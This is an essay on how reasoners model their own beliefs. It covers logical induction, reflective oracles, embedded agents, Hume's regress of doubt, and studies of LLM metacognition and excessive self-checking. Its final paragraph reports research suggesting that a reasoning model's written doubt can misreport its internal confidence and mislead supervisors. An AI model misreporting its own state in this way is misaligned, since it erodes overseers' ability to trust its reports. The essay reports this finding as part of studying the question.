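*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers a weaker standard that a limited reasoner can meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. For every sentence φ there is a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The paper writes the share's price on day n as P_n(φ), and a price of 75 cents means that the reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.75 on that day. Alongside the market, a slow mechanical process proves theorems and publishes them.

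A trader is a procedure for profiting from bad prices. Each day it issues buy and sell orders based on all prices up to and including that day's. It must be efficient, meaning that the time it needs to write its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share every day. Until the proof appeared, it would be risking the money it had spent. After that, each share would be worth a dollar, and its profit would grow by 50 cents a day without limit.

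A logical inductor is a sequence of market prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits. A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings, across all scenarios consistent with the published theorems, are bounded below but not above.

Self-reference is manageable because of a further restriction that a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, so it cannot buy heavily at 49.9 cents and sell heavily at 50. If traders could switch abruptly, no price would balance the market for the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today", because they would all buy below 50 cents and all sell at or above it. With continuous orders, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

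Garrabrant and colleagues use this to construct a logical inductor that an ordinary program can compute. Each day, the program merges a growing collection of traders, each on a limited budget, into a single firm. It then searches for prices at which the firm's trades on day n can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any scenario. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, guarantees that such prices exist. The firm can therefore never gain more than a dollar in total. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no efficient trader can.

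This requirement implies that if an efficient procedure generates a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even when the proofs are so long that they won't appear until much later. It also implies that if the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

### Beliefs about one's own probabilities

An inductor's prices are the output of a computation, so sentences about them are ordinary mathematical sentences, and the market prices those too. The Introspection theorem covers a list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, ... that an efficient procedure can write down, together with lower bounds aₙ and upper bounds bₙ that such a procedure can work out from the prices. Let ψₙ be the sentence "aₙ < P_n(φₙ) < bₙ", which asserts that today's probability for φₙ lies between the bounds. For any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink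 to zero, there are errors εₙ that also shrink to zero, such that on every day n:

if aₙ + δₙ < P_n(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then P_n(ψₙ) > 1 − εₙ

if P_n(φₙ) is below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, then P_n(ψₙ) < εₙ

So when its probability is clearly inside or clearly outside the bounds, the inductor becomes nearly certain of which, because traders can read today's prices. If φₙ is priced at 75 cents and shares in "my probability for φₙ is between 0.7 and 0.8" are selling cheaply, a trader can read the price of φₙ and buy those shares, which will pay out. An inductor that kept mispricing such sentences would lose money without limit. The inductor's belief about its own probability is grounded as well as accurate, since the traders that set the price of that belief respond to the probability it describes.

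A related theorem concerns the inductor's estimate of its own probability. That estimate converges to the probability itself:

P_n(φₙ) ≈ E_n[P_n(φₙ)]

Here E_n is the inductor's expected value on day n, and ≈ means the difference vanishes as n grows. The same holds for an estimate of an estimate, so in this model, adding doubts about doubts does not change the inductor's estimate in the limit.

The Introspection theorem leaves a gap within δₙ of each bound, and paradoxical sentences end up in that gap. Consider one sentence for each day n:

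χₙ: "my probability for this sentence on day n is below 0.8"

If the inductor is confident of χₙ, its probability is above 0.8 and χₙ is false. If it doubts χₙ, its probability is below 0.8 and χₙ is true. By the Paradox Resistance theorem, the price converges to the threshold in the sentence, whatever that threshold p between 0 and 1 may be. Here this means that

P_n(χₙ) → 0.8 as n grows.

If the price were 75 cents on infinitely many days, χₙ would be true on those days, each share would pay a dollar, and a trader that bought them would make 25 cents a share. If the price were 85 cents on infinitely many days, χₙ would be false on those days, and a trader could sell shares at 85 cents and never have to pay anything out. In either case, a trader that limited how many unsettled shares it held could exploit the market. The same argument rules out any price that stays a fixed distance from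 80 cents.

When the price is very close to 80 cents, the traders lose their advantage, because their orders cannot change sharply enough to depend on whether the price is above or below 80 cents. They can still bet on how often the sentences are true overall. A trader that bought a share every day at about 80 cents would gain 20 cents whenever the sentence was true and lose 80 cents whenever it was false, so it would break even if 80% of the sentences were true. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the running proportion of true sentences keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%.

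They compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner who asks how likely you are to be less than 80% confident of this very claim at ten tomorrow morning. As ten o'clock approaches, confidence above 80% gives you reason to doubt the claim, and confidence below 80% gives you reason to believe it. Your confidence therefore moves so close to 80% that you cannot tell which side of it the scanner will show.

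The contrary oracle machine with its threshold at 0.8 also ended up with a probability of 0.8, but the two numbers have different meanings. The machine's output is random, and nobody could predict it better. A deterministic program computes the inductor's price, so each χₙ is either true or false, and anyone with the time to compute the price exactly can check which. The inductor's 80% measures what efficient methods can detect about the inductor on that day.

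### Trust in later beliefs

Löb's theorem keeps an agent that acts only on proof from endorsing the judgements of its future self. Logical inductors do better here. Let f(n) be some later day. On lists of sentences that an efficient procedure can write down, an inductor's probability converges to its present expectation of its later probability:

P_n(φₙ) ≈ E_n[P_f(n)(φₙ)]

An inductor that expected to become more confident tomorrow would therefore already be more confident today. A further theorem, called Self-Trust, considers the cases in which the later probability turns out to be high. Let I be a switch that is 0 when P_f(n)(φₙ) is at or below a threshold pₙ and rises smoothly to 1 just above it, and let T be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then, with an error that vanishes as n grows,

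E_n[T × I] ≥ pₙ × E_n[I]

Dividing both sides by E_n[I] shows, roughly, that if the inductor supposes it will later give φₙ a probability above pₙ, it now gives φₙ a probability of at least pₙ under that supposition. For example, an agent with this property might currently doubt supplier B. If asked to suppose that more thought will make it 95% confident in B, it would answer with a confidence of at least 95% under that supposition.

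The smooth switch matters because the inductor should not trust its future self completely. Consider the sentence "on day f(n), my probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later probability is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so an inductor that supposes this correctly gives the sentence a probability near 0 now. If it supposes only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives roughly 0.5. The inductor generally trusts its future self, but it can still disagree about sentences that would mislead that future self.

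None of this contradicts Löb's theorem, because the inductor never proves that whatever it comes to believe is true. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, and for large enough n, the inductor is nearly certain on day n that no proof of f(n) or fewer symbols derives a contradiction from its axioms. This resembles the trust people gain in arithmetic through long experience. But the inductor's probability that the axioms are consistent, with no limit on proof length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms can neither prove nor refute their own consistency. These results assume that the axioms are in fact consistent.

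### Guarantees without a date

All of these results describe the limit as the number of days goes to infinity, so the error εₙ may be large on any particular day. The guarantees also apply only to sequences of sentences that an efficient procedure can generate, not to a single question about a single sentence. Whether an inductor's beliefs about its own probability for a particular φ are accurate on a given day depends on whether it has learned by then how sentences about its prices relate to those prices.

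The logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about a market's probabilities on any single day. This follows from a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call Closure under Finite Perturbations, which says that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. Someone could set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to 0 on day 23, and it would still be a logical inductor. On that day it would also be wrong about itself, because it would give probability 0 to the true sentence "my probability for φ is below 0.1". It would then recover, but an observer who asked about that sentence on day 23 would get a wrong answer.

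No program can compute a general deadline for the recovery either. Suppose one could compute, for every theorem and every degree of confidence, a day after which the theorem's price would stay above that level. The price of a sentence that is not a theorem settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. By checking for a missed deadline while also searching for a proof, the program could decide whether any sentence was a theorem, which is known to be impossible. The learning rates are therefore uncomputable for every logical inductor, including any faster one designed later.

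Garrabrant and colleagues do not propose their algorithm for practical use. It runs extremely slowly and cannot focus its computation on a question that matters for a decision. It is also not guaranteed to have sensible beliefs about what would follow if a sentence it has rejected were true. An agent choosing between suppliers needs such beliefs about the order it will not place, so an inductor's accurate self-knowledge does not by itself solve the five-and-ten problem.

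### A place for the agent among its own hypotheses

Most theories of learning agents use a different kind of reasoner, one that starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts weight between them as evidence comes in. Such a reasoner can rely on learning the truth only if the truth is on its list. Suppose the hypothesis π is true and has starting weight w. The reasoner's overall prediction ζ is the weighted average of all its hypotheses, so for any sequence of events x,

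ζ(x) ≥ w × π(x)

The reasoner never treats something that actually happens as impossible, and its predictions gradually become accurate. If π is missing from the list, this inequality is no longer guaranteed, and neither are these results. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called the requirement that π be in the list a "grain of truth".

The condition is hard to meet when the thing to predict is also a reasoner of this kind. Self-AIXI, the idealised agent that forecasts its own future actions, needs its own policy among its hypotheses. That policy is the rule "take the action with the best expected result, given my forecasts of the environment and of myself". Suppose its hypotheses are all the policies that an ordinary program can carry out. Self-AIXI's policy depends on an average over all of them, which no ordinary program can compute, so the policy isn't among them. Adding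 it changes the average, which changes the policy, and the new policy is missing again.

The same difficulty affects players who try to learn each other's strategies, because each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others. After Kalai and Lehrer posed the problem, other researchers proved several impossibility results and found only small sets of strategies that met the condition. A set containing only one equilibrium strategy for each player meets it, but leaves the players nothing to learn.

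*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* solves the problem with reflective oracles. Its list contains every strategy that a randomized program can carry out with such an oracle, including all the computable ones. A program with the oracle can also average over the list and find a best response to the average, so that best response is already on the list. The same construction yields a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, which earlier work had left as an open question.

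The paper proves that when players know the rules of an infinitely repeated game, their play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. It extends the result to players who don't know the rules if they use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

A complete reflective oracle remains an idealisation. According to the paper, one exists that is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce successive approximations that converge on the right answers, but there is no way to tell from the program how close it has come. For a finite set of queries that refer only to one another and make a limited number of calls, Fallenstein and colleagues show how to find suitable answers by solving an ordinary game. This method makes small cases workable but gives no practical way to build an agent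 that considers every computable possibility.

### An agent that counts itself as part of the world

An agent can predict its own actions accurately and still treat them as separate from everything else. Self-AIXI has one set of beliefs about its policy and another about its environment, and learning about the first tells it nothing about the second. Meulemans and colleagues call such agents decoupled. Their alternative, the embedded agent, assigns probabilities to whole universes, each of which specifies the agent's behaviour together with everything around it. The difference appears in the starting probabilities:

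decoupled: P(my policy and the environment) = P(my policy) × P(the environment)

embedded: P(my policy and the environment) need not split in this way

The difference affects choices when the environment contains similar agents. For example, two manufacturers might run identical copies of one purchasing agent, and both might want supplier B's last brackets. Each copy can hold its price or outbid the other. Each gains 3 if both hold and 1 if both outbid. If only one outbids, it gains 5 and the other gains 0. This game is a prisoner's dilemma.

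A decoupled agent reasons that the other copy's choice is already fixed. If the other holds, outbidding earns 5 instead of 3. If the other outbids, outbidding earns 1 instead of 0. It therefore outbids, as does its copy, and each gets 1. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. Let s be the probability that the other copy does the same as this one. The expected gains are then

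hold: 3s

outbid: s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s

Holding is better if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. For exact copies in the same situation, s is close to 1, so both hold and each gets 3.

Philosophers disagree about which agent is rational. Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, and neither copy's choice causes the other's. Evidential decision theory judges an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential approach suits agents that are part of the world they predict. Their theorems show what such agents will do, but someone who thinks only effects should count can accept them all and still call the choice a mistake. The reflective-oracle agents of Fallenstein and colleagues follow causal decision theory, so both would outbid in this game.

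Embedded agents can expect to resemble each other without being told that they do. Meulemans and colleagues give their most general agent a starting belief that favours universes with short descriptions. A universe with two agents that run the same program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent begins by expecting some similarity. The agent also needs a grain of truth, now about the entire universe including itself, and reflective oracles again provide this. The resulting agents predict each other consistently, even though each prediction must account for the others.

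The main convergence result of Meulemans and colleagues concerns what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how its behaviour correlates with that of others. They also define a stricter equilibrium that uses the agents' true similarities, but the general guarantee covers only the subjective one. An agent may therefore correctly predict everything that happens and still be wrong about what would have happened had it chosen differently, because it never makes the choice that would reveal the error.

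Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance to current agents built on language models, which also use one network to predict their observations and their own actions. But the theorems do not apply to language models, because a language model has no reflective oracle and nothing in its training works like the traders that exploit every systematic error an inductor makes about its own prices.

### Accurate self-prediction and motives

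A reasoner can therefore refer to itself without falling into contradiction. It can remain stably uncertain about the few sentences designed to thwart it and be nearly certain about most others. But the self-knowledge in these models is narrower than what a manager wants when asking the purchasing agent why it chose B.

In the work on grains of truth, a policy maps everything that has happened so far to probabilities for the next action. Suppose one agent picks the fastest supplier and another picks the first supplier on a list that is always sorted by delivery time, fastest first. The two agents always make the same choice, so they count as having the same policy. An agent with perfect knowledge of its own policy could therefore predict every order it will place and still not know which of the two rules it follows.

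A logical inductor has somewhat more information to use. Its accurate beliefs are about the price of a sentence, which depends on the combined trades of many traders. Knowing that φ is priced at 75 cents doesn't reveal which traders were responsible. The inductor could in principle form beliefs about that too, since its own computation is a mathematical object. But somebody would first have to express "delivery time decided the order" as a precise sentence about the computation, and the Introspection theorem doesn't show how to find that sentence.

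## Whether doubt about one's own reasoning must go on without end

Doubts about doubts leave a logical inductor's estimate unchanged in the limit, but a logical inductor has unlimited time. An agent that has to order brackets this week might check its reasoning, wonder whether the check was sound, check that too, and never place the order. The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that a reasoner who followed reason alone would end up believing nothing.

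### Hume's shrinking belief

Hume begins with arithmetic. The rules of addition are certain, but people make mistakes when they apply them, and merchants set out their accounts to guard against such errors. Someone adding up a long column should therefore trust the total only as far as their past record with such sums justifies.

Suppose that the purchasing agent adds up several hundred prices and concludes that an order is within budget. Hume's argument then runs as follows.

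1. The agent can make mistakes in addition, so it must correct its conclusion by a second judgement about how often it gets such sums right.
2. It can also misjudge its own record, so a third judgement must correct the second.
3. The third judgement needs a fourth, and so on without end.
4. Each correction removes some confidence, even if its verdict is favourable, because that verdict is itself only probable.
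5. Nothing finite survives an endless series of reductions, so no confidence remains.

Hume gives no figures, but commentators who use probability theory have usually read the last step as a multiplication. If each new doubt leaves 95% of the confidence that was there before, then

after 10 doubts: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

after 50 doubts: 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

and the product approaches zero as the doubts continue.

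Hume could find no error in this argument, but he thought no one had ever lost all belief because of it. Nature compels people to judge, he wrote, just as it compels them to breathe. After the first two corrections, thinking becomes strained and the ideas grow faint, so later doubts have little effect on belief. He concluded that belief is more a matter of feeling than of pure reasoning. This explanation relies on a human weakness, and a machine that could perform its thousandth check as easily as its first would lack this protection.

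### The term missing from the multiplication

An endless product of numbers below one can be greater than zero. For example, 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × ... approaches 1/2, because its factors get close to one quickly. Charles Sanders Peirce and Willard Van Orman Quine both criticised Hume on these grounds. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2020), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, consider the criticism correct but beside the point, since Hume never suggests that people judge more and more reliably at higher levels. They object to the multiplication itself, because it ignores cases in which the agent has misjudged its reliability but still gets the right answer, as it might if two slips cancel out.

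Let p(0) be the probability that the agent's conclusion about the budget is right, p(1) the probability that its judgement of its own reliability is right, p(2) the probability that its judgement of that judgement is right, and so on. Let a be the probability that a judgement is right if the one above it is right, and b the probability that it is right if the one above it is wrong. The rule of total probability then gives

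p(k) = a × p(k+1) + b × (1 − p(k+1))

The multiplication keeps the first term and drops the second. To see what difference this makes, let a = 0.99 and b = 0.04 at every level, so that p(k) = 0.04 + 0.95 × p(k+1). If the series never ends, every level has the same probability p, and p = 0.04 + 0.95p. Therefore

p = b / (1 − a + b) = 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8

The agent is still 80% confident after infinitely many doubts, even though, on these figures, its sum has only a 4% chance of being right if it has misjudged its reliability. Atkinson and Peijnenburg's own example uses 0.9 and 0.5, and the probability settles at 5/6.

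The table shows what happens if the series stops after a finite number of levels. The last two columns give the agent's confidence in its sum, first if the highest judgement is certainly right and then if it is certainly wrong.

| Levels of doubt | Multiplication | Full formula, highest judgement right | Full formula, highest judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
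| 50 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The gap between the last two columns is 0.95 to the power n, where n is the number of levels. The multiplication produces the same numbers, but here they measure how much the highest judgement can affect the first one. Atkinson and Peijnenburg conclude that the influence of distant doubts does shrink to nothing in Hume's regress, and they suspect that he confused this influence with the belief itself. Further doubts can also raise the probability. With a = 0.8, b = 0.3 and a highest judgement that is as likely to be right as wrong, the probability rises from 0.55 to 0.575 and then towards 0.6 as levels are added.

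Hume's result holds in a special case. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, shows that Hume seems to have used a scale on which zero means having no opinion either way, or 50% in modern terms. On the modern scale, zero would mean certainty that the order is over budget, not scepticism. The full formula settles at 50% whenever b = 1 − a, for example when a = 0.975 and b = 0.025. This is like passing a message along a line of messengers who each reverse its meaning one time in forty, so that after enough messengers it is worthless. Millican suggests that Hume may have pictured repeated checking as a chain of testimony like this. But an agent that overrates its skill at addition may still add well, so b can be greater than 1 − a, in which case the agent's confidence stays above 50%.

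A sceptic could reply that the agent has to estimate a and b with the same fallible reasoning. Atkinson and Peijnenburg note that their argument also works with ranges instead of exact values. Ranges help an agent that knows roughly how reliable it is, but not one that has no idea.

### Whether reason requires another check

Both versions of the calculation assume that the agent ought to keep adding levels. Millican denies this and gives a practical case. Suppose you have to solve a quadratic equation, a wrong answer will cost you $1,000, and you have solved 95% of such equations correctly in the past. If someone offers to insure you against a mistake, the insurance is worth 5% of $1,000, or $50, so you have a good reason to think about your own reliability as well as the equation.

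If you worry that the 95% figure is wrong, the sensible response is to go back to your records and count again. To check how accurate your self-assessments are, you would need a record of earlier ones and independent evidence of how they turned out, which hardly anyone has. If you did have these, and they showed that your estimates were always three points too high, you should lower the 95% to 92% and pay up to $80 for the insurance, but you would still give the same solution to the equation. At the next level up, you would almost certainly have no data.

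Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid objected that a favourable check should strengthen a belief. If you recount your record and get 97%, you have reason to be more confident in your solution. Millican thinks the objection shows that Hume's argument is incomplete but does not refute it.

Hume's defenders answer that any stopping point is arbitrary. Ted Morris calls it "sheer dogmatism" to stop after one assessment unless someone can show that assessments at that stage are infallible. Henry Allison likewise argues that a fully responsible but fallible reasoner has no principled place to stop. They draw on the principle that a reasoner should consider all the information it has, including information about its own mistakes.

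Millican answers that this principle covers only information the reasoner has, and a guess about one's accuracy four levels up is not evidence. Reflection's track record also gets worse at higher levels, where people become confused and lose sight of the original problem. A chess player who broods over past mistakes while the clock is running usually plays worse. Hume himself recommended treating reason as a cause and examining how often it leads to the truth. By that test, a method is bad if it makes people abandon conclusions they get right more than 90% of the time.

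Some interpreters think that Hume only meant to discredit a rival theory, on which belief is a deliberate act of judgement. Millican replies that the argument could discredit that theory only if reason required endless checking. He adds that Hume left the argument out of his *Enquiry* of 1748, perhaps because he had noticed the flaw.

Millican gives the better account of what reason demands, although a lack of data about one's self-assessments does not prove that they are good. Atkinson and Peijnenburg's result makes this lack of data less worrying, because if the agent knows roughly how each level depends on the next, complete ignorance about distant levels can change its first judgement only slightly.

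### Being unsure what one's own confidence should be

An agent can also be unsure how confident its evidence entitles it to be. Suppose it thinks the right degree of confidence in supplier B is equally likely to be 90% or 70%. The natural compromise is 80%. If it then doubts that the two figures are equally likely, it should change its confidence only if it has a reason to favour one of them. Uncertainty about the right degree of confidence therefore doesn't generally lower confidence.

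In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for deferring to one's own later opinions, which he called reflection:

P(A | my later probability for A will be r) = r

Under this rule, someone who expects to be 90% confident tomorrow should be 90% confident now. A person who breaks it can accept a series of bets that each look fair at the time but together guarantee a loss. Logical inductors follow a similar rule in the limit. But the rule is wrong for anyone who expects to reason badly. If the purchasing agent knows that next week's software update will make it trust every supplier completely, its future certainty about B is no reason to trust B today.

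To avoid this problem, the rule could refer to an ideal reasoner with the agent's present evidence:

P(A | the rational probability for A on my evidence is r) = r

An example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, which David Christensen and Adam Elga developed further, seems to refute this, although it looks hard to deny. You glance at a clock that has one hand and no marks. The hand points to one of sixty positions, and you know your eyesight can narrow it down to the true position and its two neighbours. The hand is in fact at 20, so you should give a probability of 1/3 to each of 19, 20 and 21.

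But you cannot tell that these are the right probabilities. If the hand is at 19, you should divide your confidence between 18, 19 and 20, and for all you know it is at 19. Let A be the claim that the hand is at an odd number.

- If the hand is at 20, the rational probability for A is 2/3, because two of 19, 20 and 21 are odd.
- If the hand is at 19, it is 1/3, because only one of 18, 19 and 20 is odd.
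- If the hand is at 21, it is also 1/3, because only one of 20, 21 and 22 is odd.

So the rational probability for A is 2/3 only if the hand is at 20, and in that case A is false:

P(A | the rational probability for A is 2/3) = 0

Under the rule, this should be 2/3. Averaging doesn't help either, because your best estimate of the rational probability is 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, but the probability you should have is 2/3.

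Elga's solution is to defer to the opinion the ideal reasoner would have after learning that it is the ideal one. The reasoner who gave A a probability of 2/3 can then work out that the hand is at 20 and lowers the probability to 0, so the two sides agree. The example doesn't depend on self-reference, because A is only about a clock, whereas the sentences covered by the Paradox Resistance theorem mention the reasoner's own probability.

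You could think about the clock all day without learning whether 2/3 is the right probability, but you would have no reason to abandon that estimate. To improve it, you would have to look at the clock again. This supports Millican's view that a further level of reflection is useful only if it brings in new information.

### Deciding how long to deliberate

Even if endless checking does no damage to belief, it takes time. Economists and computer scientists who study bounded rationality, or decision-making with limited time and computing power, face a similar regress. An agent that wants to deliberate for the best length of time has to work out how long that is. This also takes time, so the agent has to decide how long to spend working it out.

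The usual ideal is to keep thinking while the expected benefit exceeds the cost. For example, suppose each hour of delay costs the manufacturer $15. Another hour spent comparing suppliers has a 10% chance of finding an offer that is $200 cheaper, so it is worth $20 on average and the agent should continue. If the chance falls to 5% for the hour after that, that hour is worth only $10 and the agent should stop. In the 1990s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a theory of how a program can choose its own computations.

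Calculating the 10% exactly might take the agent longer than the hour it was trying to save. Practical systems therefore use a rough estimate that takes almost no computation, often made by looking only one step ahead, and do not deliberate about the estimate. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon proposed a simpler rule, which he called satisficing. The agent sets a standard, such as a price below $4 and delivery within a week, and takes the first offer that meets it. A fixed time limit works similarly.

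All these rules end the regress by leaving one choice unexamined at the moment of decision. Past results can still justify that choice without more deliberation by the agent. A designer can compare stopping rules over thousands of past orders and keep the one that saved the most money.

The table of repeated doubts suggests another stopping rule, which is to stop once further doubt of this kind could not change the decision. Suppose the agent should place the order if it is more than 70% confident that the order is within budget. After 50 levels, its confidence must lie between 74% and 82%, whatever it might conclude at higher levels. That whole range is above 70%, so the agent can stop.

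### Do language models act on their own confidence?

To use such rules, an agent needs an indication of how likely it is to be wrong. A language model's probabilities for the next piece of text might provide one, but the model may not be able to use them to make other decisions. Ackerman (2025) tested this in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, using methods adapted from research on animals. Psychologists let an animal skip difficult trials and observe whether it skips the ones it would get wrong. They don't have to ask the subject how confident it feels, which matters for language models because their training text contains many human descriptions of doubt.

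In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each of a series of difficult questions itself or pass it to a teammate, and it aims for the team to get as many right as possible. The model first sees how the teammate did on similar questions. Ackerman had already asked the model all the questions separately, so he could check whether it passed the teammate the ones it had got wrong. He tested 17 models, released between February 2024 and August 2025, on questions of fact and scientific reasoning.

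A model might also pass on a question because it looks difficult, perhaps by being long or full of symbols. Ackerman therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related once the effects of other measured factors are removed. A value of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. He controlled for the question's topic, length and style and, where possible, for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

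The partial correlation between getting a question right earlier and choosing to answer it in the game was at most 0.3. Many models showed a connection that chance was unlikely to explain, but few did so on all four sets of questions. For models whose probabilities were available, Ackerman also measured how widely each had spread its probability over the possible answers. This measure of uncertainty predicted delegation better than earlier correctness did, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better on both measures.

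Surface cues often influenced delegation as strongly as the model's own uncertainty did, and they could mislead. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they were better than average at them. Nearly 30% of the question features that predicted delegation were misleading in this way. Some models were also reluctant to delegate at all, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever did better in the game than either it or its teammate would have done alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions.

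These results are indirect evidence of a usable confidence signal. Ackerman controlled for the cues he could think of, but others may remain, and developers may have taught some models which kinds of question they are good at. The models' probabilities were also a mediocre guide to correctness. A right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one in 50 to 75% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. Even a model with full access to these probabilities would often delegate the wrong question.

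The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is given a question from the earlier test and told that its previous answer was wrong, but not what that answer was. To avoid repeating it, the model must predict what it would have said. Because any change of wording can alter a model's answer, Ackerman compared the result with a version in which the model was told that its previous answer had been "lost in transmission".

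Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best made only about half the changes they should have made. A model could also get this result by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choice noisier. Ackerman could rule out all three explanations on both sets of multiple-choice questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. An earlier report on the project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, adds that when GPT-4o changed its answer, it picked its original second choice 73% of the time on factual questions and 44% on scientific ones. Choosing randomly among the three remaining options would give about 33%.

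Both games test the first level of self-assessment, where a model judges whether its answer is right or predicts what its answer would be. Neither tests whether a model can judge how good its self-assessment is, which is the next step in Hume's regress.

### Models that keep checking

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. These chains often contain phrases such as "wait, let me check", sometimes dozens of times. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, measured how useful such checks are. They collected chains of thought from four openly available models on mathematics problems and used GPT-5 to label each step.

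Steps in which a model commented on or reconsidered its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the text. They were most common on MATH500, the easiest problem set, and less common on the competition problems that the models found difficult. For one model, Qwen3-8B, Long and colleagues reported that 40 to 58% of these steps rechecked an earlier result, and most of the rest changed strategy. About 85 to 95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

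A recheck can be worthwhile even when it confirms the result. If one recheck in ten catches an error, and an error in the order costs $1,000, the purchasing agent should spend a few cents on each recheck. The problem is that the models do not concentrate their checks where errors are likely.

Long and colleagues therefore built a stopping rule from experience. They stored the model's earlier rechecks of its own reasoning, each labelled by whether it had found an error. When the model begins a new recheck, their system looks up similar cases. If those rechecks almost never found an error, the system inserts a short instruction to move on. This reduced the amount of text the model generated by up to 20.3% without loss of accuracy. Hume also wanted reasoners to consult the history of their mistakes, but here that history gives the model a reason to stop checking.

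Checking may also continue long after the model has found its answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that, across five models, between 41 and 52% of the text came after the earliest step at which the model would have given its final answer if asked. This figure somewhat overstates the waste, because nobody can tell whether the answer will change until the model has finished. The pattern varies with the task. On problems about networks of connected points, *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) found that models seldom wrote much after reaching the correct answer, but a large part of the text before it was checking.

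More reflection often accompanies failure. *Know When to Stop* (2026) examined 960 attempts by a small model at competition problems and reports more unproductive self-reflection in incorrect attempts than in correct ones of similar length. This doesn't prove that reflection caused the errors, since a problem the model cannot solve may produce both. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports that, in 83% of its failed attempts, a model with 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly returned to lines of reasoning it had already ruled out. A model with 7 billion parameters did so in 52%. In these tests, the models always wrote the most probable next piece of text. When they chose with some randomness, the figures fell to 48% and 38%.

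### A failure to stop or a reason to doubt

In extreme cases, a model repeats the same sentences until it reaches its output limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens (short pieces of text) appeared at least 20 times. At temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable next token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses to competition problems. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%.

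The smaller model looped in 51% of responses on hard problems and in 13% on easy ones. In one loop that Pipis and colleagues examined, it got stuck because it had not learned what to do next, rather than because its reasoning so far called for endless checking. They gave the larger model the text that the smaller model had written just before it got stuck, and the larger model made substantial progress without looping.

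They explain how this can happen with a small calculation. Suppose that in the training text the writer makes progress 70% of the time and goes back to an earlier point 30% of the time. The step that makes progress differs from problem to problem, and the model cannot tell which of five possible steps is the right one. It therefore divides the 70% among them:

each step forward: 0.7 / 5 = 0.14

going back: 0.3

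Going back is now the most probable single choice, so at temperature zero the model goes back, faces the same choice, and goes back again. Its training text favoured progress, and it loops only because progress was hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues demonstrated this with small networks trained to find paths through a graph, and they caution that real reasoning models are more complicated. They also found that each repetition makes the model more likely to repeat again. In Hume's regress, by contrast, every new check weakens the belief being checked.

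Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, although the smaller models still wrote much more than necessary. A justified doubt would go away when the agent obtained better evidence or when the remaining risk was too small to matter, not because someone changed how the program selects words.

The length of a chain of thought doesn't distinguish the two. *NeuReasoner* (2026) uses a language model as a judge and instructs it to look for three or more consecutive steps that rewrite the same equation, switch between two methods without ruling anything out, restate the goal or recheck cases already covered. A long derivation passes if it keeps narrowing the possible answers. This is a workable standard for mathematics, but it can miss a justified doubt that the model can't resolve, like the doubt about the unmarked clock.

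A model may also keep checking because it fails to use information it already has. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of reasoning models, reports that their hidden states carry signals about whether an answer is correct, but that the models do not reliably use these signals to stop checking. If so, a model may write that it is unsure while its activations indicate that the answer is right. The written doubt would then misreport the model's state, and a supervisor who trusted it would order more checks for no benefit.

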